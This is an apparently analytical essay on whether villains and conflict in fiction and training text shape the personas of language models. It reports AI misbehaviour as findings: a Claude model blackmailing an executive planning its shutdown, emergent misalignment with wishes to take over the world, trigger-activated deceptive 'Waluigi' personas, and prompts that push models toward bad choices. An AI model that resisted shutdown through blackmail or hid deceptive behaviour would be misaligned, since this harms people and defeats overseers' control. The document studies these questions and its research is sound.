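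Larger and more careful counts of characters are becoming easier. *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films* (2026) used Gemini to identify the protagonists and antagonists in films, and compared its choices with a person's for 262 characters from 30 films. Gemini's score, which penalises both missed characters and wrong picks, was 74.8% for whole casts but 93.7% for major characters. Most of the errors involved minor characters. The study used these labels to find that live-action films had cast women as antagonists far less often than men throughout this century. The same method could sort major characters by what they want, which would bear more directly on whether fiction skews the personas language models adopt.

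### Do villains act while heroes react?

A common saying about plots is that villains act and heroes react. The villain has a plan, and the hero spends the story trying to stop it. If that is right, most of the characters who start things could be villains, even if villains make up a small part of the cast.

The Victorian data give this some support. Extraversion, which includes assertiveness, is higher than average in antagonists and lower in protagonists. Carroll and colleagues describe the male protagonists as pleasant and conscientious but lacking in power, and readers found them less interesting than the antagonists. But protagonists score highest on constructive effort, and building a school or helping a stranger is also action. *Computational Representations of Character Significance in Novels* (2026) cites a finding that protagonists move from place to place more than minor characters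 do, which is another sign that they are active.

Ratings of characters from more popular stories support the saying even less. *Ousiometrics* (2021) draws on more than 70 million ratings of 2,000 characters from 341 books, films and television series, on 464 pairs of opposite traits. Much of the variation between characters reduces to a few dimensions. One runs from Fool to Hero, and characters at the Hero end are powerful, capable, purposeful and intelligent. Another runs from Angel to Demon, and characters at the Demon end are dangerous, depraved, corrupt and arrogant. The two dimensions are at right angles, so knowing that a character is capable and purposeful does little to predict whether they are corrupt.

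Methods that reduce many ratings to a few dimensions often put those dimensions at right angles by design, so the right angles need careful interpretation. But the method does not determine which traits group together. If the purposeful characters in popular stories were mostly the corrupt ones, "purposeful" and "corrupt" should have landed near each other on the same dimension. Instead, "purposeful" is grouped with "capable", and "hero" is opposite "fool". This is the best evidence counted so far against the idea that fiction teaches readers to distrust characters who get things done.

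Research using the same approach suggests that purely Demon characters are uncommon. In *The queer Hero versus the Fool bias of the queer trait* (2026), 3% of characters perceived as straight received a purely Demon label, compared with 5% of those perceived as queer and 6% of those portrayed as queer in the stories. Among characters perceived as straight, 26% received the Hero label. Many characters get mixed labels, however, and the Demon figures exclude those who are only part Demon.

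How much the saying matters depends on what counts as acting. If only the character who makes the first move counts as an agent, villains have an advantage, since a murder has to happen before a detective can investigate it. Under the broader definition of an agentic character, the detective counts too. That definition seems more relevant to AI agents, which usually get their tasks from someone else, as a detective gets a case. In Anthropic's blackmail test, too, the executive made the first threatening move by planning the shutdown.

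A corpus could contain few power seekers and still have a lot of scheming, because heroes scheme too. A list of motives doesn't cover their methods. Detectives lie to suspects, and Odysseus gets home partly by deceiving nearly everyone he meets. Betrayal isn't limited to villains either. Edmund, whom most readers would call flawed but good, betrays his brother and sisters to a witch in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*.

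### Machines in fiction

Fictional AI looks considerably worse than fictional people. *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025) used a language model to list 824 works of science fiction in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The model then recalled the important decisions in each work, described what the machine did, and generated alternatives. When people judged a sample of these choices, only 21.2% of the fictional machines' decisions matched what people wanted. Saving a seedling, as the rubbish-collecting robot WALL-E does, counts as a match, while HAL 9000's refusal to let an astronaut back into the ship does not.

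The 21.2% is a share of decisions, so it doesn't measure how many of the machines are good. The model was prompted for morally charged moments, which would exclude a ship's computer that correctly reports the oxygen level for a whole film. A helpful robot that makes one terrible choice might be represented by that choice alone. The same selection would affect human characters, since a list of their most important ethical decisions would include Macbeth's but not his doctor's.

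People also labelled answers to only 51 questions, so even if every question supplied one original decision, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The 824 works include 95 scientific books, and one of the examples is the paperclip maximiser from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a philosopher's thought experiment about an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Because the plots were generated from the model's memory, some are wrong. One answer has Skynet, the military computer in *The Terminator*, launching nuclear weapons to preserve life on the planet, when in the film Skynet sees humans as a threat to itself. That error removes a motive of self-preservation, which someone counting power seekers would want to know about.

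SocietyByte's *Threat, liberation and relationship* (2024) describes a study that sorted films about AI into three types. The AI is evil in threat stories, good in liberation stories, and more mixed in relationship stories. Romantic and parent-child relationships between humans and AIs eventually fail, but friendships can survive an early rejection if the human and the AI go on a mission together. These types can't show whether fictional AI is mostly hostile, because a film would count as a threat story only if its AI were menacing. Showing that would require counting the films of each type, along with films whose AI went unmentioned because it worked properly. SocietyByte does report that another study found portrayals of AI in films to be usually negative.

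The evidence that fiction leans toward bad behaviour is therefore stronger for machines than for people, but weaker than the 21.2% figure suggests. It also mixes several kinds of bad behaviour, some of which are different from wanting power. HAL kills to protect the mission and its secrets, and other fictional robots do harm because a human villain orders them to.

### What happens to the power seekers

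Novels rarely present their power seekers as people to imitate. Readers in the Victorian survey strongly disliked antagonists, with average dislike scores of 1.38 for men and 1.21 for women, compared with −0.37 and −0.47 for protagonists. Antagonists also tend to lose. Overcoming Bias suggests that our favourite fiction shows what sort of people we regard as heroes and villains, and how often they get what they deserve. On that view, villains' frequent appearances mostly show what people disapprove of.

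However, a novel that condemns blackmail can still contain an example of a cornered character turning to it. If the character writes the blackmail letter on page 80 and faces disgrace on page 400, a system that predicts the next passage has to predict the letter before it gets to the disgrace.

By condemning a deed, a novel can tie it to a recognisable kind of person. Carroll and colleagues describe the antagonists as assertive, volatile and unreliable, but also dull and conventional. The protagonists are quiet and steady, "curious and alert but not aggressive", and friendly without being especially outgoing. A company might describe the assistant it hopes to build in much the same way as these protagonists. A model trained only on these novels would have good reason to predict that a polite, conscientious and curious character will cooperate.

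The models that Sermanet and colleagues tested usually rejected the fictional machines' choices. Without special instructions, 79.4% of their answers matched what people wanted, but a prompt designed to push them toward bad choices reduced this to 23.3%. The first result shows that a model can learn a story about a murderous computer without endorsing the murder. We can't conclude that the novelists' disapproval is responsible, because these models had also had safety training.

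Readers also disapprove least of some of the most capable schemers. Carroll and colleagues found a few characters readers couldn't easily classify, including Becky Sharp in *Vanity Fair* and Heathcliff in *Wuthering Heights*. These characters are disagreeable or dangerous, but also adventurous and open-minded, and readers often pity them or grudgingly admire them. Becky is clever, good company and short of money, and her society gives her few honest ways to get it. A tally of villains might leave her out, though she is a more plausible model than Dracula for a resourceful assistant in trouble.

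## How much conflict is there in training text, and where?

Dolma, an openly published collection of text for training language models, has about 3 trillion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes. *Vanity Fair*, at about 300,000 words, is about one part in eight million of that. A single novel about a schemer like Becky Sharp can hardly matter at that scale, so the argument about fiction depends on how much other text resembles it and whether such text has more effect than its length suggests.

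### Rating conflict in millions of passages

The most detailed measurement of conflict in training text comes from Teagan Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*. They scored about 13.3 million passages from 3.7 million Dolma documents on 12 features of storytelling, and called the result NarraDolma. Five of the features concern characters as agents: conflict, point of view, emotion, thought, and change in a character's condition. The other seven cover setting and events, including how clearly a passage establishes its time and place.

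To get from human judgements to 13 million scores, the researchers first drew 51 million three-sentence passages from 15 million documents. A program trained to recognise narrative scored each passage. The researchers filled three quarters of their sample with passages that were probably narrative and chose the rest without regard to that score. For ordinary web pages, they also balanced the sample across 24 topics so that common topics would not dominate.

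One researcher then rated 400 passages from 1 to 5, and others rated some of the same passages as a check. For conflict, 1 means none, 3 means it is noticeable but not dominant, and 5 means the passage is fundamentally about it. The team gave the same task to three large language models, compared their ratings with the human ones on 200 passages, and picked Gemma 4 31B because it was cheap and openly available. Gemma rated 5,000 passages. The team then trained a much smaller model, NarraBERT, to reproduce Gemma's ratings, tested it on the other 200 human-rated passages, and ran it on the full sample.

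The table shows how much raters agreed about conflict at each stage. Alpha, a standard measure of agreement, is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance.

| Comparison | Alpha | Average difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.768 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 with people | 0.753 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 4 31B with people | 0.748 | 0.59 |
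| Qwen3-235B with people | 0.644 | 0.64 |
| NarraBERT with people | 0.719 | 0.54 |

NarraBERT's ratings match human ratings nearly as well as human ratings match each other, although one researcher supplied most of the human ratings. An error of half a point is large on a five-point scale, but random errors largely cancel out in an average over thousands of passages. Averaging would not remove a consistent bias. If NarraBERT tended to score any mention of a court as conflict, for example, its average for legal text would be too high however many passages it scored.

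### Where the conflict is

Most training text contains little conflict. The five agency features, which include conflict, average near the bottom of their scales. Johnson and colleagues warn that absolute figures from their sample don't carry over to raw Dolma, because they deliberately included extra narrative. They also left out source code, scientific papers and formal mathematics. Both choices probably raise the average for conflict, so raw Dolma is likely to contain even less of it.

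The average level of conflict is low, but it varies a lot by source. Reddit and Project Gutenberg (a library of mostly old, out-of-copyright books) score high on both conflict and point of view, while Wikipedia scores low on both. Web pages about crime and law score high on conflict but low on point of view.

Two passages from the sample illustrate this last difference. In a news report, a court in Norwich finds a woman guilty after a doorman says she demanded to know who had her handbag and then punched another woman. In a Reddit post, someone who was abused as a child explains why they had to forgive the woman who abused them. Both involve conflict between two people, but the news report doesn't describe the attacker's thoughts, while the Reddit post consists almost entirely of the writer's thoughts.

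Novels and confessions seem more useful than court reports to a model learning personas. A court report mostly links one situation to one act, while a novel or confession also gives the person's reasons, excuses and tone of voice. If this is right, Gutenberg and Reddit should shape a model's predictions of how people act under pressure more than crime news does. But most of Reddit isn't fiction, and Gutenberg includes sermons and histories as well as novels.

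Conflict also varies separately from inner life. Johnson and colleagues found that point of view, emotion and thought tend to rise and fall together, while conflict is grouped with changes in a character's condition, the number of events, and references to particular times and places. More than half the documents from Reddit and Gutenberg were in the top quarter of the sample for inner life, but almost none of the documents about crime, politics and history were. Documents about crime and law, and those from Wikipedia, scored highest on the group that includes conflict. Wikipedia probably scored high because its articles are full of dates and places, so the combined score is a poor substitute for the conflict rating itself.

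A document's source is also a weak guide to its content. Averaged over the 12 features, Reddit documents vary slightly more than the whole sample does, and web pages about literature vary about as much. Only factual sources such as Wikipedia are much more uniform. A developer who dropped Reddit to reduce conflict would lose many peaceful posts, such as those about tattoos and laptops, and would still have conflict from other sources, such as court reports.

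We can't tell from any of this how many schemers the text contains, because the raters counted every sort of conflict, even a struggle with a piece of technology. The story about the farmer and the seed potatoes would score well with or without the moneylender, and so would a patient's complaint about an insurer.

The method can also miss scheming, because three sentences are too few to show a plot unfolding. Much of what Iago says to Othello sounds like a friend's reluctant concern, and a rater who saw only three sentences of it might record a mild worry about a marriage. The same pipeline could rate text for deception, or for attempts to gain control over someone, if people first labelled a few hundred longer passages. Those ratings would be much more relevant to the argument about fiction. Johnson and colleagues also did not train models on different mixtures of text, so their scores describe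 what is in the corpus but do not show that it affects chatbots.

### How much of the text is fiction?

Fiction is a small category on the open web. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into 24 formats. A large language model labelled about 80,000 pages, and a small classifier learned to copy its labels. The classifier's format labels matched the large model's on 92% of the pages the large model had labelled with confidence.

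Creative writing, the category closest to fiction, made up 1.9% of the tokens. It covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics. Fan fiction has no category of its own and would mostly fall here.

Developers usually filter such a collection for quality before training on it, and the choice of filter changes the share of fiction considerably. One filter below favours educational pages, and another favours pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. The last column is a mixture that Wettig and colleagues tuned for performance on two question-answering tests.

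| Format | Before filtering | Educational filter | Conversation-based filter | Tuned for tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 1.9% | 1.3% | 5.4% | 0.3% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Comment sections | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Essays, memoirs and other long non-fiction | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% | 4.5% |

The largest share of creative writing in any of the four collections is 18 times the smallest, though all four come from the same web pages. Before filtering, the other four formats make up nearly half the text. They often describe real people in trouble, partly because editors and bloggers also prefer events worth telling.

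Books add to this, and they once made up most of a model's training text. The first GPT was trained on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, many of them romance and fantasy. Google's BERT, which followed in 2018, was trained on the same novels and about three times as much text from Wikipedia. Roland and So call the continued presence of novels in training data a "striking historical accident", since nothing about the training method requires them.

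Meta reported that books supplied 4.5% of the training mix for its first LLaMA model, in 2023, and web pages 82%. Roland and So cite a count by the journalist Alex Reisner, who found that about a third of some 170,000 books in LLaMA's training set were fiction. That would make fiction books about 1.5% of the mix. If 1.9% of the web pages were creative writing, they would add about 1.6%, bringing fiction to roughly 3%. Using the conversation-based filter's 5.4% instead would bring the total to about 6%.

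This estimate is rough because Reisner counted titles, novels may be longer or shorter than the other books, and Meta filtered its web pages in its own way. But it is hard to reconcile with Roland and So's remark that LLaMA's training data contains a "massive preponderance" of fiction, because fiction was a minority even of the books. Stories about AI must be a much smaller share than fiction as a whole.

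Outsiders cannot do even this much for the leading commercial models. OpenAI disclosed in 2020 that two collections of books made up 16% of GPT-3's training mix, but did not say which books they contained. The companies behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini have not published the share of fiction for their current models. Open corpora are better only in that anyone can examine them. Wettig and colleagues point out that two of the best known, FineWeb and DCLM, came with no summary of their contents.

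If fiction is about 3% of training text, most of the conflict a model learns from probably comes from elsewhere. If strong conflict were four times as common in fiction as in other text, fiction would supply about 11% of it. For fiction to supply half, strong conflict would have to be about 32 times as common there as elsewhere. This makes it harder to attribute what models know about conflict in general to novels. The attribution is more plausible for scheming, which could be much more concentrated in fiction.

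### Does a small share mean a small influence?

Even a small share of a very large corpus is a lot of text. Wettig and colleagues sorted 200 billion tokens and classified 1.9% as creative writing, which is equivalent to nearly 30,000 novels. Commercial models train on many times more text. A model can therefore learn how blackmail goes even if most of its training text is about other things.

Developers also repeat the text they value. Meta trained LLaMA on its books about 2.2 times on average, but on most of its web pages only about once. Books made up less than 2% of the stored text but 4.5% of what the model processed, so an estimate of fiction's share based on file sizes would have been too low by a factor of more than two.

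Fictional stories also appear in other formats. Reviews retell plots, encyclopedias summarise them, and people on forums argue about whether a character deserved to die. A classifier would label none of this as creative writing. Deleting every copy of *Macbeth* from a corpus would still leave thousands of school essays about ambition in the play.

To test what novels add, Roland and So trained two versions of BERT, a model that guesses a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 500 million words of novels. On Wikipedia articles that neither version had trained on, the Wikipedia version guessed 65% of the words correctly and the version with novels guessed 63%. But the version with novels was better at a couple of dozen words, including words about people and what they might do, such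 as "you", "she", "him", "know", "want" and "could".

The gap was much larger on novels that neither version had trained on. The Wikipedia version guessed 54% of the hidden words correctly, and the version trained on novels guessed 66%. Training on novels roughly doubled the probability that BERT typically gave to the correct word.

To find where novels had helped most, Roland and So then ranked 50,000 passages by the improvement and read the top one from each of 50 writers. All 50 passages had more than one character, and nearly all came from a turning point or climax, such as a fight, a reconciliation or the discovery of a clue. Conflict between characters, or relief from it, drives these passages. In one, a woman in a hospital bed sees a man clench his jaw and thinks he wants to argue with her, but he then offers to bring her dinner.

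This suggests that Wikipedia prepares a model worst for tense scenes between people, and that novels add most there. But Roland and So did not read a random set of passages for comparison. If most pages of a popular romance or thriller contain several characters and some tension, a random list would look similar. BERT was also tiny by current standards, and a quarter of its training text was novels. A model trained on far more blogs and forum posts might learn much of the same material from those.

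A larger experiment supports the idea that some text matters more than its quantity suggests. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) sorted the training corpus of OLMo 3, an open model, into 576 regions using the topics and formats of Wettig and colleagues. They estimated how much a typical document from each region helped the model on four tests by comparing the changes that learning the document would make to the model with the changes that would improve its answers. Of the 24 topics, literature had the largest estimated benefit for social reasoning relative to scientific reasoning.

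They checked the estimates by making the model unlearn the regions that seemed most helpful. Its score on SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations, typically fell by 1.6 percentage points more than when it unlearned randomly chosen text on the same topics. On the other three tests, the difference was close to zero or slightly reversed.

The "literature" topic covers criticism, linguistics and philosophy, while a chapter of a novel about a first date belongs under social life, so this result doesn't prove that novels are unusually helpful. The most helpful region for social reasoning was literature in the format of customer support. Its documents average 245 words and contain a lot of dialogue, so they are clearly not novels. The scores are also averages per document, so a very small region can score high while contributing little in total. The result still supports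 the narrower claim that short exchanges between people, real or fictional, can teach a model more about social situations than their share of the corpus would suggest.

Token share can also overstate fiction's influence. Some of the creative writing is song lyrics and nature poems that contain no agents. Most of the characters in the rest are probably decent, as they were in the large collection of role-play scenes. Fiction's influence on a given prediction also depends on the prompt. A model continuing a routine office email has a great deal of business writing to draw on, so fiction may contribute far less than 3% to its next sentence, though it may contribute far more if the email reads like the opening of a thriller.

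## How could a pattern in plots become a persona prior?

An email that reads like the opening of a thriller can pull a model toward fiction only if something the model learned from stories affects the character it writes. Plots could have this effect by making schemers more common among characters in general, by tying scheming to a particular role such as "AI", or by teaching a model what usually happens next in a story, whoever is in it. All three explanations assume that a chat model is still largely predicting what some character would do.

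### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues named this assumption the persona selection model in February 2026, but they don't claim to have originated it. In 2022 the computer scientist Jacob Andreas described language models as models of the people who write text, and a pseudonymous writer, janus, described them as simulators that can run many characters without being any of them. People soon argued about what lay behind the characters. A popular cartoon showed a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. The RLHF Book, an online textbook on post-training, recounts a March 2023 discussion in which one writer asked whether there might be nothing but masks. Another, Gwern, replied that masks don't compute, so something underneath must do the acting.

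The 2026 version predicts that training a model to give a certain answer to a certain input makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would answer that way. The best-known evidence is emergent misalignment. Researchers trained models to write insecure code in reply to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express wishes to harm people or take over the world. The code had nothing to do with world domination, but someone who slips security holes into a colleague's program is more likely than most to be malicious. When the user openly asked for insecure code in the training examples, the same code no longer had this effect. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act rather than to bully.

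The school play also suggests a reason to doubt that fiction matters much. Iago's lies are clearly marked as part of a play, so a model could learn them as facts about Iago, or about stage villains, and learn nothing about the Assistant. For plots to skew the Assistant's behaviour, the model has to apply something it learned from fiction to the Assistant.

In its strictest form, the theory treats post-training as Bayesian conditioning. The model starts with a range of guesses about who is writing, and each training example strengthens the guesses that predicted it. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, partly because post-training does seem to create some new mechanisms. They expect that much heavier post-training could produce goals that belong to no persona, but they did not find that the theory became worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training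 increased greatly.

Other writers are more sceptical. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* calls persona theory an incomplete model of current and future AI behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's general ability to keep characters distinct and coherent. If so, what looks like a model selecting a villain is partly a breakdown of that ability, which the number of villains in fiction would not explain.

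### The base rate of schemers

The simplest way plots could shape a persona prior is through how often each type of character appears. If fiction contains more schemers than other text, a model that learns from both should start with a higher estimate of how common they are. An example with invented figures shows how large this effect could be.

Suppose that 20% of the agents in fiction are schemers, against 5% of the agents elsewhere, and that fiction supplies 10% of the text and 10% of the agents. The blended rate is

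0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 5% = 6.5%

So although schemers are four times as common in fiction, fiction raises the overall rate only from 5% to 6.5%.

But a model rarely has to predict what an agent will do without any context. Suppose the prompt is 20 times as likely to occur in fiction as in other text. The weight that the model should give to fiction is then

(0.10 × 20) / (0.10 × 20 + 0.90 × 1) ≈ 69%

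and the expected share of schemers is

0.69 × 20% + 0.31 × 5% ≈ 15%

The next table repeats the calculation for other amounts of fiction. The 3% row uses the rough estimate for Meta's LLaMA, and everything else is still invented.

| Fiction's share of the text | Schemers, with no cue | Schemers, if the prompt is 20 times likelier in fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5.5% | 10.7% |
| 5% | 5.8% | 12.7% |
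| 10% | 6.5% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 8.0% | 17.5% |

A cue that a scene is a story can matter more than fiction's share of the training tokens. Doubling that share from 10% to 20% adds 1.5 percentage points when there is no cue, while the cue adds almost 9 points with the same corpus. Removing half the fiction would only reduce the cued rate from 15.3% to 12.7%, but making the prompt look like ordinary office work would bring it back to 6.5%.

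Genre alone can't take the rate above 20%, the share of schemers in fiction. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, so if this kind of reasoning applies, the prompt must also have pointed to a schemer in particular. Suppose it includes a detail, such as a compromising secret, that is six times as likely in text about schemers, whether or not the text is fiction. That detail would raise the rate from 6.5% to 29% without the genre cue, and to 52% with it. Two more independent details of the same strength would raise the 52% to over 97%. A model could therefore blackmail at a very high rate in one test even if schemers are uncommon in its training corpus.

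Models seem to infer what kind of document they are in. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats, without the formatting that indicates a user's turn. The model continued the text as part of the data file behind a programming notebook, where such a line might plausibly occur, rather than writing a poem.

Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives an example in which flattery signals the genre. In the early days of chatbots, people often got better answers by having the model continue a dialogue with Alice, a smart and honest assistant. Some went further and wrote about Jane, who has an IQ of 9,000 and a computer of unlimited power. Nardo argues that Jane should give worse answers than Alice. No truthful narrator describes anyone that way, so the text is probably fiction, and supposed geniuses in bad films make silly mistakes whenever the plot requires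 it. Nardo didn't measure this, but the reasoning matches the calculation above, since the description of Jane makes fiction more likely, which in turn makes the habits of fictional characters more likely.

Nardo thinks that adding a sentence that swears the story is true does not solve the problem, because that sentence is also part of the text. Novelists often write such sentences. Anyone who designs a safety test and wants the model to treat it as real faces the same difficulty. Post-training has an advantage because it changes the model directly instead of giving it another sentence to interpret.

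### What text leads a model to expect of an AI

The blended rate covers all agents, but a model learns very early in post-training that the Assistant is an AI, and few agents in ordinary text are AIs. If one agent in a thousand is an AI, and 60% of those are schemers (invented figures again), removing all of them would change the overall rate by about 0.05 percentage points. But the starting estimate for a character the prompt introduces as an AI would be 60%.

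A small category is also easier to change. Doubling the number of AI characters by adding only decent ones would cut that 60% to 30%, and would take only a tiny amount of new text. Doing the same for all agents would mean doubling the number of agents in the whole corpus.

Marks and colleagues report that, early in post-training, AI assistants sometimes express a wish to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible. They blame bad role models such as the Terminator and HAL 9000. For these characters to have that effect, a model that has only read about an AI in the third person must apply what it read when it writes as one. A 2023 experiment they cite shows that this can happen. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered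 in German, although no example in that training had shown it doing so. But the paraphrases all made the same direct claim about one named assistant, whereas stories about HAL describe Claude much less directly.

*the void*, an essay by the pseudonymous nostalgebraist, explains why the Assistant might be especially open to this influence. The Assistant's developers began with a very thin description of a helpful and harmless AI, and the model had to fill in the rest. In a comment on the essay, nostalgebraist complains that people are "incredibly specific, verbose, and imaginative" about how AI might go wrong, but treat the virtues they want in it as an afterthought. This imbalance in detail could matter as much as any imbalance in numbers. To write an AI character's next email, a model needs details about what that character would do, which a takeover scenario supplies and the word "harmless"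 does not.

Much of that detailed text is essays, research papers and forum posts. The link between "AI" and scheming could therefore exist in a corpus with no fiction, and conflict in plots would be only one of its causes.

Records of earlier chatbots are another source. In the discussion of *the void*, janus argued that models learn more from the traces of previous models than from any particular argument about AI. Janus's example is Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious in 2023 for hostile outbursts. If developers punished a later model for mentioning Sydney, the model would probably still know about Sydney and might also learn that AIs are supposed to hide such things. This is speculation. Most chatbot transcripts presumably show chatbots helping with homework and code, so their influence might well be good on balance.

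A model playing an "AI" can still draw on human characters. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, running a vending machine, promised to deliver a customer's order by hand and said it was wearing a blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues think models write such things because they build the Assistant partly from human personas. An AI that handles a company's email has much in common with an employee, so what a model learns from its corpus about employees under threat could affect how it plays that role. The general claim about plots therefore remains plausible, along with the narrower one about evil machines.

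### Protagonists imply antagonists

A model might also learn where stories tend to go. Nardo's essay on the Waluigi effect is about one such expectation. The effect is named after the spiteful double of Luigi, Mario's brother in Nintendo's video games. The claim is that training a model to have some good property makes it easier to get the exact opposite out of it.

Nardo illustrates this with a character called Bob, who agrees in a short dialogue that croissants are terrible and that a full English breakfast is the only one for a patriot. A model continuing the dialogue has to allow for two Bobs. One really hates croissants, and the other is only pretending. Nardo offers three reasons to expect the pretender:

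- Rules suggest rule-breaking. Someone who met Bob on the first page of a novel might guess that he lives under a breakfast tyranny and will join the rebellion by the end of chapter one.
- Opposites are cheap to specify. Describing a polite, clever, honest character means picking out several complicated traits, but turning that character into the reverse only means flipping the signs.
- Protagonists imply antagonists. In *101 Dalmatians*, Roger and Anita love dogs and simple pleasures, and before long Cruella de Vil arrives, who hates dogs and wants money and fur.

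The first two reasons don't depend on fiction. For the first, Nardo points out that a forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that people there keep bringing them up, and that a law against motorbike gangs suggests there are gangs. *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, a follow-up from September 2023, illustrates the second with words such as "supercilious", which are hard to define from scratch but easy to reverse once defined. But a character can be easy to describe and still be rare, and it isn't always clear which character is the opposite. The opposite of a helpful assistant could be one who refuses to work, sabotages the work, or gives cheerful bad advice.

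Only the third reason depends on plots, and it predicts that a cruel character will appear, not that the kind one will turn cruel. Cruella enters the story as a second character, and Anita still loves dogs. If a model learned from such plots that a kind character will soon meet a cruel one, it could expect the cruelty to come from the user. To expect the Assistant itself to turn cruel, the model would have to learn from a different sort of plot, in which the good character was hiding something or becomes corrupt.

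Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, give the effect a mathematical form. They treat a model's behaviour as a product of personas. Each persona has its own probabilities Pᵢ for the possible outputs o, and a weight βᵢ:

P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

The personas' weights add up to one. Raising the weight of a benevolent persona, Luigi, moves the model's behaviour toward his. During later training, developers often require overall behaviour to stay close to where it started, to protect the model's other abilities. If the push toward Luigi exceeds the movement allowed, other changes in the weights must offset the excess. Lee and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much of this offset must come from personas opposed to Luigi. If only neutral personas lose weight, an opposed persona, Waluigi, must gain some.

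Both conditions matter. If the developer lets the model's behaviour move further, there may be no Waluigi at all. And if the weight comes from other well-behaved personas, the lower bound shrinks and can vanish. The model might become more like one particular assistant and less like helpful librarians and nurses, without any sinister persona gaining weight. Lee and colleagues also caution that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are names for components of a probability model, which may not match anything identifiable inside a trained language model. Their proof does not use stories, so if real models do behave this way, the antagonists in fiction need not be the reason.

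### Can a bad turn be reversed?

Nardo also conjectured that a chatbot can turn from Luigi into Waluigi but not back. Polite behaviour fits both a sincere Luigi and a Waluigi who is pretending, but a single rude outburst rules out Luigi for good. A long enough conversation should therefore end with Waluigi. As evidence, Nardo cited conversations in which the Bing chatbot became hostile and never became friendly again.

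Commenters soon found a flaw in the essay. One imagined a Luigi who always says A and a Waluigi who says A or B with equal probability, each with a 50% chance of being the speaker at the start. Luigi is twice as likely as Waluigi to say A, so each A doubles the odds that the speaker is Luigi. After ten A's, the chance that the speaker is Waluigi has fallen to 1 in 1,025. However long the conversation lasts, the chance that B ever appears never exceeds 50%, because that was the initial chance that the speaker was Waluigi.

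The same holds for other starting points. If the model is a good enough predictor, the chance that a hidden villain is ever revealed cannot be higher than the chance that there was one at the start. So conversation length matters less than Nardo supposed, and the persona prior matters more.

Other commenters defended the conjecture by noting that models have limited memory. A model that can see only the last ten replies can never assign odds above 1,024 to 1 in favor of Luigi, so each new reply has a small chance of being a B, and one will eventually appear. This is right, but the wait can be very long. In the toy example, it would take about 1,400 more replies for the chance of a B to reach 50%. With a memory of 100 replies and one reply a second, it would take far longer than the age of the universe. Nardo conceded that the turn is not inevitable, and noted that a model can get stuck in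 other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly.

Nardo's better reply was that the remaining Waluigis are fully deceptive and behave exactly like Luigi until some phrase triggers them. Good behaviour is then no evidence against them. But this also means that a long conversation is no more dangerous than a short one unless it includes the trigger. In the email test, the news of the shutdown could be that trigger.

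The conjecture also assumes that bad characters stay bad, but some reform, such as Scrooge and Edmund in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*. One commenter guessed that after a lapse a model would assign about a 95% probability to Waluigi, because plots in which a character goes from good to bad and back to good exist but are rarer. Nobody in the discussion counted such plots.

Authors have more freedom than their characters do. A double agent who has betrayed a friend cannot undo it, but the author can reveal that headquarters ordered the betrayal, or that the whole chapter was a dream. If a model predicts what an author would write next, and not just what the character would do, then a return to decency remains possible after any line of dialogue.

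Further training can undo much of the damage from harmful training. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) scored models on how misaligned they described themselves as being. The average was 0.04 before harmful training, 0.53 after it, and 0.19 after training meant to repair the damage. The repair was incomplete, and the models' descriptions of themselves may not match how they act. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that a model that has become misaligned must stay that way.

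### When the story calls for a fall

Marks and colleagues raise the possibility that a model is simulating a whole story in which the Assistant appears, and that the Assistant might go wrong more because the plot requires it than because of its own character. They call this "narrative agency". Their examples are *Breaking Bad*, in which a chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord, and *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which a soldier doesn't know that his captors have programmed him to kill.

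In such a story, the helpful character is sincere about being helpful. The soldier has no plan to betray anyone, so examining his motives before the trigger would reveal nothing. If a model can write an Assistant like that, testing the Assistant's values at the start of a task would not show how the task will end. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether this should count as agency, since nobody in the story wants the outcome. But they think researchers could study it with some of the same tools they use for personas, because simulated narratives also come from the training data.

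Narrative agency could explain the blackmail even if scheming characters are not overrepresented in fiction. Anton Chekhov advised playwrights not to put a loaded gun on stage unless someone is going to fire it. Writers mention things because they will matter later. Real inboxes are full of messages that lead nowhere, but the one in Anthropic's test contained a planned shutdown and the secret affair of the person planning it. A model that has learned this pattern from fiction would predict that someone will use the affair. The model writes only the Assistant's part, so the Assistant is the only character it can have act on that prediction.

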